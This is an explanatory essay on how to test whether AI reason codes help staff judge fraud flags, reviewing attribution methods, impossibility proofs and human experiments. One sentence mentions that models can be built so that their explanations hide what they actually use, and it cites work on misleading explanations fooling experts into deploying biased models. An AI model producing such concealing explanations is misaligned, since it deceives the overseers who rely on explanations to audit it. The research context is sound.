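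If the variation comes from random sampling inside the method, more samples will reduce it. Krishna and colleagues raised the number until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 3,000 samples for LIME on their tables of defendants and loan applicants. More samples don't help when the factors are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no ranking of correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

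To see why the proof holds, suppose rent and household size contain nearly the same information, and two classifiers predict equally well, one relying on rent and the other on household size. A faithful ranking must put rent first for one classifier and household size first for the other, so the reasons may switch whenever the agency retrains. A ranking that never switches is unfaithful to one of the classifiers. Leaving the two factors unordered avoids this problem but makes the ranking incomplete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a similar solution, proving that separate numbers for each factor can fail even for very simple models if one group of factors is correlated, and that numbers for whole groups can work. An agency could apply this by showing "rent and household size" as one code.

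Stability alone proves little, because software that printed "income mismatch" for every claim would be perfectly stable.

Another test runs different explanation methods on the same case. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The researchers used such accounts to define six measures of disagreement. For example, two methods might pick the same top three factors for a claim, with income mismatch first, but disagree about the other two. One ranks change of address above rent and treats all three factors as raising the score, while the other ranks rent above change of address and treats rent as lowering the score.

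| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Factors on both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Factors in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared factors that push the score the same way | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Factors with the same position and direction | 1 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of factors in the same order | 2 of 3 |
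| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

A screen with room for two factors would show the change of address under the first method and the rent under the second.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes with each input. On a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with twenty factors, about as many as in the invented benefit file. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where they scored whole regions of the image.

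Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP and the removal test gave the income mismatch different numbers above because they measure different things. But a caseworker sees only one list and cannot tell that another method would have sent her to a different part of the file. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are faithful to the model either, since two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model. Staff might then get more consistent reasons, but someone would still have to check those reasons against the model.

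Specialists have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and practitioners, common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, two suggested using a measure such as fidelity, and the other 12 relied on personal rules or had no answer. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the explanations staff see may be the ones a data scientist found plausible. Staff are also most likely to accept a wrong flag when the reasons given for it are plausible.

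### What an attribution leaves open

A caseworker can't conclude from "income gap: +0.50" that a smaller gap would have given a lower score. Suppose the score depends only on the gap between declared and recorded income, the average score is 0.10, and a claim with a gap of £400 scores 0.60. SHAP attributes 0.50 to the gap, the whole difference from the average. It would give the same explanation whether the score keeps rising as the gap widens or peaks at £300 and is still falling at £400, in which case a slightly smaller gap would raise the score.

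In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, each factor's number depends only on that factor's contribution. SHAP meets both conditions.

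The theorem imagines a user who has to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near this case, for example that the score rises with the income gap or that it falls. She may use any rule she likes, but only on the attribution. Sensitivity is her chance of accepting the second account when it is true, and specificity is her chance of keeping the first when that is true, each taken for the model that suits her rule worst. Then

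sensitivity + specificity − 1 ≤ 0

The left side is Youden's J, which is the same as discernment, so her rule can't be guaranteed to beat a coin toss. The proof uses two models that behave differently near the case but receive the same attribution, much like the two income-gap models.

The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to take many shapes, such as neural networks of moderate size, and not to linear models, including ordinary scorecards. The factor must also have more than a few possible values, so the theorem doesn't cover a yes-or-no item such as "incomes differ". It describes the worst case, and the problem might be less severe in the models that organisations use.

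Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at more typical cases. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing, both on whether raising a factor would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the factor. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

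They recommend testing the model directly by changing the factor and rerunning the case many times. A staff screen could show the result as a counterfactual, such as "with a gap of £100, the score would have been 0.35". Unlike the attribution, this would answer the caseworker's question about the model.

Earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that developers can also build a model so that its explanations hide what it uses.

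An explanation can pass all of these tests even when the flag is wrong, because the tests only measure how well the explanation matches the model, not whether the model is right about the claimant. Fidelity still matters because, without it, the caseworker may use her phone call to ask about a fact that had little to do with the flag. An agency can reasonably reject reason codes that fail a fidelity test, but passing doesn't show that they will help anyone.

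### Predicting the model and rating the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three simplified tasks for testing explanations with people. In forward simulation, participants see a case and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations.

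These tasks can expose codes that nobody understands. If caseworkers can't tell whether "length of residence" raised or lowered the score, they will struggle to predict the model's output, and the agency can reword the code. But by design, the tasks don't measure whether the model is right. A caseworker who predicted the classifier perfectly and acted on her predictions would accept every flag, and her discernment would be zero. Caseworkers also have little need to predict the output, because it is on their screens.

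Explanations are also tested with ratings, which are easy to collect. Participants rate how satisfied they are with an explanation, how well they understand it or how far they trust the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected some kind of rating alongside measures of behaviour. It warns that people may report high trust in a system that agrees with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also warns about ratings, as well as proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for the real task.

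*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment modelled on how conference organisers match submitted papers to expert reviewers. Participants compared a short summary with several candidate articles, and some saw passages highlighted by common explanation methods. Most of those who saw the highlights believed they helped, but this group made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

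Anyone choosing between the versions by satisfaction survey would have picked the one that did harm. Another tool in the same experiment highlighted sentences similar to those in the other document, without explaining the model. People who used it did better than both other groups. The participants were not conference organisers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to organisers, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge whether an explanation is helping them.

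Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret when the model is bad. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on whether misleading explanations can fool domain experts into deploying racially biased models. If an explanation did fool them, they would report high trust in a survey, and a manager could easily mistake that for success. An agency can still use ratings to learn whether staff find a screen tiring or confusing, which affects whether they use it.

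### Measuring what people do with advice

Behavioural measures avoid this problem only if they account for whether the advice was right. Eight of the experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure distinguishes good changes of mind from bad ones. The most common measure, the accuracy of final decisions, also gives high scores to people who blindly agree with an accurate system.

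Ten of the experiments used a newer pair of measures that counts only the cases in which the person and the system at first disagreed. Suppose a caseworker judges 100 claims before she sees the classifier's output. In 20 of them she is wrong and the classifier is right, and she switches to its answer in 12. Her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. In another 10 she is right and the classifier is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 7. Her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The measures exclude the other 70 claims because she and the classifier agreed from the start, so her final answers are little evidence of how she uses advice.

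These measures require a judgement made before the advice appears, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. Many caseworkers see the flag as soon as they open the file, so an agency that asked them to judge first would be testing a different way of working. Discernment can be measured without an earlier judgement, so it suits their usual way of working better.

Experiments also need representative participants, however good their measures are. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. Novices lack the outside knowledge that might help domain staff use reason codes well.

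### Programs as stand-ins for testers

Because trials with professionals are expensive, some researchers first run trials on software that simulates them. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, trained simple models to simulate fraud analysts. Each model received the transaction, the fraud score and one type of explanation, as an analyst would, and learned from 1,000 past transactions to predict which were fraudulent. The researchers compared its performance on 500 other transactions with that of a model trained without explanations. No type of explanation made a significant difference, which matched the result of an earlier trial with real analysts.

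This match is weaker evidence for simulation than it looks. Guo and colleagues' proof implies that a capable simulated analyst should gain little from reasons computed from the file. The simulation also leaves out time pressure and persuasion, through which reasons might help or harm real analysts. Martin and colleagues found that their simulated analysts predicted real analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud score alone did. They recommend simulation for choosing which explanations to test on people, but say it can't replace those tests.

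Language models are a more recent substitute for human participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five published experiments with people, to test whether the models would rank the types of explanation in the same order as the human participants had. The correlation between the rankings averaged 0.65 over all five experiments, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It was highest for how likely people were to watch a recommended film (0.76) and lowest for how willing they were to follow advice after a refused loan (0.51).

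The experiment closest to flag review concerned reliance on advice, and the average correlation there was 0.67. But it had only three conditions to rank. Three of the six possible orders correlate positively with any given order, so a random ranking has an even chance of a positive result. All 14 models had positive correlations, but for six of them the margin of error included zero. The researchers learned little about reliance from a text version, because the language models were already very accurate without advice.

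Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work best when the explanations differ greatly in kind and have large effects on people. Two wordings of the same reason code would meet neither condition. Language models also lack a caseworker's targets, fatigue and memory of local employers. Kenny and colleagues suggest using the method to supplement user testing and to choose which explanations to test with people.

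### Four groups for a test on the real task

A trial with real staff has to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score, and the effect of what the reasons contain from the effect of seeing any reasons at all. For this it needs four groups, or arms. One group sees only the case data. A score-only group also sees the classifier's score. A third group sees the score with its reason codes. The last sees the score with a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but has random or irrelevant content. In an invented trial at the benefit agency, the groups might stop payments at these rates:

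| What staff see | Faulty claims stopped | Sound claims stopped | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case data only | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Score only | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| Score with reason codes | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| Score with placebo | 88% | 39% | 49 |

The second row shows that the score produced the whole 15-point gain in discernment and that the reason codes only made staff more willing to stop payments. The placebo row shows that almost any list of reasons would have had that effect. An agency that compared only the first and third rows would report that its "explained AI" produced the gain. If the placebo group had behaved like the score-only group, the effect would have come from the content of the codes, and better wording or selection might help.

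Published designs often leave out one of these groups. In the reliance experiment that Kenny and colleagues adapted for language models, the control condition had no AI advice, and both other conditions combined advice with an explanation. A better result in those conditions could therefore come from the advice alone. The fraud-analyst trial that Martin and colleagues describe had a group with only the transaction data, a score-only group and three groups with different explanations. This design can measure what explanations add to a score, but it has no placebo group, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations' content from the effect of their presence.

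The placebo has to be believable. If it mentions a change of address for a claimant who has never moved, the caseworker will notice the error and may stop trusting the screen, which is a different effect from the one under test. A better placebo lists true facts from the file that hardly affected the score. Since placebos could harm real claimants, the agency should use closed cases whose outcomes it knows from full investigations. It could also add a group that reads notes by an experienced colleague, because Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline.

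All groups in a trial need similar cases. Staff shouldn't judge the same claim twice, so each group may see different claims, and some sets will be harder than others. In the fraud trial, according to Martin and colleagues, mistakes by the fraud model alone would have lost 10.2% of the possible revenue on one group's transactions and 16.4% on another's. The margins of error overlapped, but a gap of that size could hide the effect of an explanation or be mistaken for it. An agency can reduce the problem by rotating the same claims through all four groups, so that different caseworkers see each claim with different information.

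The trial also needs more decisions than most agencies would guess. Suppose two groups each judge 200 sound and 200 faulty claims, and accept about 75% of the sound ones and 25% of the faulty ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference in their discernment is then about 12 points, so the trial could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. With 1,000 claims of each kind per group, the margin falls to about 5 points. Both figures assume that every decision is independent. But a strict caseworker is strict on most of her claims, so ten people judging 200 claims each provide less evidence than a hundred people judging 20 each.

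## Online experiments with lay participants

Online experiments can collect thousands of decisions cheaply, without disrupting a benefit office. Researchers recruit people through sites such as Prolific, which pay small sums for taking part in studies, and randomly assign them to screens with or without reasons. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* collected 3,840 decisions from 240 people and paid each of them £2.50, or £600 in total. Three car experts had determined the right answer to every case beforehand, and the researchers chose cases so that the AI's advice was right exactly 75% of the time. They could therefore count every time a participant accepted wrong advice. An agency can do this only for flags that someone has fully investigated.

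The volunteers differ from domain staff in several ways. The car experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so few of its participants would have had expert knowledge. Little depended on the volunteers' answers. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) paid £2.00 for taking part and a penny for each correct answer. Participants had no queue of waiting cases, and those in the car experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Neither experiment told them whether their answers were right, so they could not learn from feedback when to doubt the advice.

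Some of these conditions could make volunteers more careless than staff, and others more careful, so the acceptance rates in these experiments are a poor guide to what a fraud team would do. The difference between two randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because both groups worked under the same conditions.

### Early findings on empty and persuasive reasons

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested placebo explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they showed that such explanations can still increase trust.

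Real explanations can also mislead people. The same review of earlier work describes two experiments from 2021. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people accept more advice, whether or not it was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people who could see how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case. A caseworker, for example, might study the reason codes and overlook a payslip in the file.

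*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023) found that showing people which features mattered most improved their discernment. They adopted more correct advice and were no worse at overriding incorrect advice.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which the control explanation only repeated the AI's verdict and degree of certainty, both already on the screen. Participants still reported using it in 34% of their decisions, compared with about 60% for the real explanations. These self-reports don't prove that the text affected their decisions. Every group saw some explanation text, so the experiment can't show whether the repetition made people more willing to accept the verdict.

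### Two experiments with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants looked at used-car listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. All of them saw an overall verdict from a language model, GPT-5.1. Half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Within each half, some participants got a short written explanation of every verdict and the others got none.

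| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| Three verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| Three verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points for people who saw all three verdicts. Discernment barely changed with the overall verdict alone and rose by 4.5 points with all three. The margin of error on that rise is about 10 points, because each group judged only 240 listings on which the advice was wrong. The researchers found no sign in their own test that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

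Participants made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were. They overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

More worryingly, when the separate photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%, as well as acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%. Participants treated the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

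Reason codes may work in a similar way. A caseworker who reads "declared income differs from employer's record" and "second change of address this year" may see two independent pieces of evidence against the claimant, even though one classifier produced both codes from the same file.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues) also used cars, with a display closer to reason codes. The 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a classifier. About half also saw a SHAP explanation limited to a few features. The classifier was right 98% of the time in testing, which left too few errors to study. The researchers therefore altered some of the data to make it fail in ways that people could notice. These errors may be easier to catch than a fraud model's ordinary mistakes.

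The researchers counted harmful switches, in which participants gave up a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and helpful switches, in which they gave up a wrong judgement for correct advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But those people also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both of these views were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers found no comparable pattern for helpful switches.

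The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility in a survey after finishing the task, so someone who had followed the AI's advice might have called it competent to justify having done so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations made the system seem more transparent, but weaker evidence that trust and a shift of responsibility caused the mistakes. A caseworker who has to sign the decision may also be less ready to hold the program responsible than a volunteer who will never learn the outcome.

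### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Medical students know more about their task than most online volunteers, though less than qualified doctors. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in seminar rooms with 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a Chinese medical school. Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five possible diagnoses. For each case, they first divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses according to how likely they thought each one was. Then they saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, with or without the symptoms that supported it, and divided the points again.

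Pay depended on how close the percentages came to the truth. For the final answer, a student who put 100% on the right diagnosis earned 2 yuan, one who put 70% on it and 30% on a wrong one earned 1.82, and one who put everything on a wrong one earned nothing. Under this rule, students earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. "Accuracy" in this experiment is the percentage placed on the right diagnosis, not the share of cases that students got right.

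When the AI was right, average accuracy was 87.4% without reasons and 93.7% with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 14.3% and 9.4%. A regression that allowed for repeated answers from the same student put the gain at 6.0 points and the loss at 4.4. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the net effect was

0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2 points

The manuscript is still a draft, and its abstract reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the main result, which differ from the regression's figures. The abstract's figures would produce a net gain of only about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the paper reports, and a break-even accuracy of 52% rather than the regression's 42%.

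The regression's figures are better supported, but they aren't precise. Within the margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from 0.3 to 8.6 points. If the gain was 6.0 points, the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 59%. The AI's accuracy was above that range, so explanations probably helped these students on average. An agency whose flags are right 40% of the time could not count on the same result.

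The averages do not show a large loss among students whose first diagnosis was correct when the AI's was wrong. These students had placed about 80% on the right answer before seeing the advice. Afterwards they placed 35.7% on it if the advice came without reasons, and 21.3% if it came with them. The wrong advice alone lowered the figure by about 44 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 14. When the student was wrong and the AI right, reasons raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

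The most able students also seem to have gained least. Khanna and colleagues ranked students by their accuracy before they saw any advice. In the top quarter, reasons raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 10.0 when it was wrong. For this group, reasons break even when the AI is right 70% of the time, just below its actual accuracy. The paper's table lists a net loss of 2.0 points for them, but the same weighting as above gives a gain of 0.4. The difference between more and less able students is statistically weak, so it may not appear in another sample. If it does, organisations with experienced staff have more to lose from explaining wrong flags than those with beginners.

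Khanna and colleagues tested whether reasons simply made the advice more convincing by calculating how accurate each student would have had to believe the AI was to change her percentages as much as she did. When the AI was right, this implied accuracy rose from 83.9% without reasons to 88.2% with them. When the AI was wrong, the figure rose from 75.8% to 79.2%. Students thus overrated the AI even without reasons, and reasons made them rate it slightly higher whether it was right or wrong. They also became more certain of their final diagnosis, including when the AI was wrong.

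Showing the AI's uncertainty did not prevent this. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, and others saw probabilities for several, which is closer to a fraud score with reason codes. With probabilities, the gain from reasons was 6.0 points and the loss was 6.6 in the paper's main table, but 4.2 and 7.2 in an appendix, so break-even is either 52% or 63%. With a single recommendation, the loss was about 3 points and could have been due to chance.

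One remedy would be to show reasons only when the AI is confident. The researchers simulated a rule that explains 45% of cases, in which the AI is right 91% of the time. They report a net gain of 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 from explaining every case. But if reasons had their average effects in every case, the rule would reduce the gain from 3.2 points to about 2.3, because the AI would be right about 59% of the time in the unexplained cases, still above the 42% break-even. The rule can be better only if reasons affect people differently when the AI is unsure, and the researchers did not test it on anyone. Under the formula, the case for the rule is clearer where some groups of flags have a precision below break-even.

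### Putting the evidence within reach

A reviewer may need the evidence more than an explanation of how the program weighed it. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. The AI was right on half of them. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used on the same screen. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the control group read text that only repeated the verdict and the certainty. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research, much as a caseworker can choose to investigate.

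| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty used its verdicts slightly less, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and some found those explanations confusing or contradictory.

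Discernment was about three times as high as in the used-car experiment. This may be partly because participants had documents that could settle a factual claim, whereas nothing in a car listing settles whether the price is fair. Warren and colleagues say the evidence helped people judge the verdicts, and participants named it as the basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much they helped. The two tasks also differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

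Real explanations led participants to read less. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with real explanations. Discernment was about the same, so the explanations may have saved reading without measurable harm. That would help in a busy office, though reviewers might miss facts that the explanation leaves out.

Participants rated the explanations as more useful than the results justify. The group shown reasons for the verdict gave them 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, and the group shown the verdict repeated gave that 4.7, but the two groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

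How easily reviewers can reach the evidence also seems to affect whether they read it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model listed its sources as links, and participants opened at least one link 22% to 28% of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents were one click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. This suggests that a reason code would be more useful with the employer's record beside it than with a reference to another database. The five-minute limit on each claim and the instruction to regard all the evidence as reasonably reliable may also have affected how participants used the evidence.

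The researchers added that time limit after a pilot in which people had as long as they liked to judge whether each claim was true. Participants often ignored the AI because they could answer by reading the documents. The researchers also changed the question to whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. Staff with plenty of time might likewise pay little attention to reason codes, whatever their quality, while staff with very little time might read nothing else.

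### Easy and hard decisions

In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance on the harder mazes, which took more effort to solve but still had one clear solution. Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when a case is hard instead because several answers look plausible, however long one studies it. Disputed benefit claims are often hard in this way.

In one experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Participants saw a classifier's answer, and about half also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The analysis used 14 biographies the classifier had misclassified. In a pilot, most people had disagreed with the classifier on each of the 14, so agreement with it in the experiment was likely to reflect its influence.

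The measure of difficulty came from how far people agreed with one another when they had no AI. If a is the share who gave the most popular answer, difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five answers to choose from. Difficulty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people spread evenly over the five answers. The researchers called a biography easy if its difficulty was at most 0.25, which corresponds to 80% agreement, and hard if agreement was below 60%.

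On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted the wrong answer less often than people who saw only the answer. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people who saw highlights accepted the wrong answer slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference on easy cases. They suggest that people who already have a good idea of the answer can use the highlights to see where the classifier went wrong, while people who are unsure have nothing to compare the highlights with.

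The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The effect varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with the classifier (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the correct profession (p = 0.118). When the researchers compared both groups with people's answers without AI, they found no significant difference between the groups at any level of difficulty. Wrong advice made people less accurate even on the easiest biographies, with or without highlights.

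The analysis left out the cases in which the classifier was right, which is a bigger limitation for flag review. Highlights that made people more sceptical of every answer would also have reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The experiment shows that explanations can reduce overreliance in easy cases, but it doesn't show whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

If this interpretation is correct, reason codes would be most useful for clearing flags that an experienced caseworker can see are wrong, such as an income mismatch caused by an obvious typing error. They would help less with the doubtful claims that staff most want support on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations are naturally suited to high-volume, easy decisions, and give content moderation as an example.

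It also suggests that domain staff could benefit where lay people do not, because more cases are easy for them. Zhang and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Wang and Yin, in which explanations of each feature's contribution helped people rely on the AI more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. The results for the most able medical students point the other way, but those students were reading a language model's account of the symptoms, which may have been more persuasive than a few highlighted words.

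### Asking for an answer first

Another way to change the display is to withhold the advice until the reviewer has given her own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as a form of "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but requires more effort from users.

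That effort could take a lot of staff time in a working office. If the benefit agency asked its caseworkers for a two-minute first judgement on each of its 800 flags, this would take about 27 hours. If they had to do a full 40-minute review of each flag before seeing the reasons, it would take more than 530 hours, and the reason codes could no longer save time by showing them where to look. The agency could ask for first judgements on only a sample of flags, which would also let it measure how often caseworkers abandon a correct view.

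People who record their own answer first can still rely too much on advice that comes with reasons. The medical students always gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, yet many abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI gave a wrong one with an explanation. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show whether answering first reduced this overreliance.

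Designers could also try to make explanations reveal when something is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect outputs specifically. In the used-car experiment, however, people did not use the visible conflict between the photograph verdict and the specification verdict. The screen didn't tell them what the conflict meant, and each explanation supported its own verdict without mentioning the other. The researchers suggest explaining the conflict or telling users how reliable the AI is when its verdicts conflict. A fraud screen, for example, might state that flags with this combination of reasons have been right only 30% of the time.

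## Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

The same three professional fraud analysts took part in two experiments on reason codes. They reviewed past payments with scores from the model that a large online shop was using at the time. In the first experiment, they made somewhat better decisions with reasons than with the score alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. In the second, which was larger and closer to their normal work, reasons slowed them down and made them more confident without improving their decisions.

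### The analysts' task

The shop, which neither research team names, checks payments with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Each payment gets a score from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and automatically declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some that the shop's own rules flag.

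The analysts therefore mostly see payments the model is uncertain about. About 15% of the payments in this band are fraudulent, so flag precision is about 15%. An analyst accepts a flag by declining the payment. Her screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items ordered, the device and its location, and the history of the card or account. In the experiments, some screens also showed the score, and others showed both the score and the six factors that had moved it most. Factors that pushed the score towards fraud were red and those that pushed it away were green, so the list, unlike a US credit notice, could include evidence against the flag.

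The factors came from LIME, from a version of SHAP for tree models, or from TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment through the trees and adds up how much each factor changed the estimate along the way.

### The first experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) used 1,300 payments, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 with the payment data only, then 200 with the score added, then 300 with each type of explanation. They could only approve or decline each payment. The discernment figures in the table are calculated from the unrounded rates.

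| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Discernment (points) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 20.1 | 59.5 s |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 5.4 | 44.6 s |
| Score with LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 17.0 | 50.3 s |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 12.9 | 43.0 s |
| Score with SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 19.1 | 45.7 s |

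Accuracy was low partly because the analysts in every group approved 75% to 82% of payments. That would be reasonable in their usual work, where most payments are legitimate, but about half the payments in this sample were fraudulent.

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, though the drop in accuracy is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.08 counted as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any explanation and the score alone. SHAP raised discernment by 13.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15.

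The three methods often gave different reasons for the same payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six factors, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME was also repetitive, using 34 of the 111 available factors and including one of them in about 90% of its explanations. Still, accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME had helped them review faster, and in this case their recorded review times matched that impression.

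### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, although a missed $2,000 fraud costs the shop far more than a missed $20 one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) therefore used percent dollar regret in a second experiment, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. This measure is the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions.

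They estimated that a legitimate payment is worth four times its amount to the shop, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future purchases. If an analyst wrongly declines it, the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the amount. Approving a fraud costs three times the amount, because the shop loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraud. The measure is then

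regret = (0.8 × legitimate amounts declined + 3 × fraudulent amounts approved) / (4 × all legitimate amounts)

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, of which two are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn the shop 8 × $400 = $3,200. She wrongly declines one legitimate payment, which costs $80, and approves one fraud, which costs $300. Her regret is 380 / 3,200, or 11.9%. If the fraud she approved had been for $500, it would have cost $1,500 and her regret would be 49.4%, though her accuracy would still be 80%.

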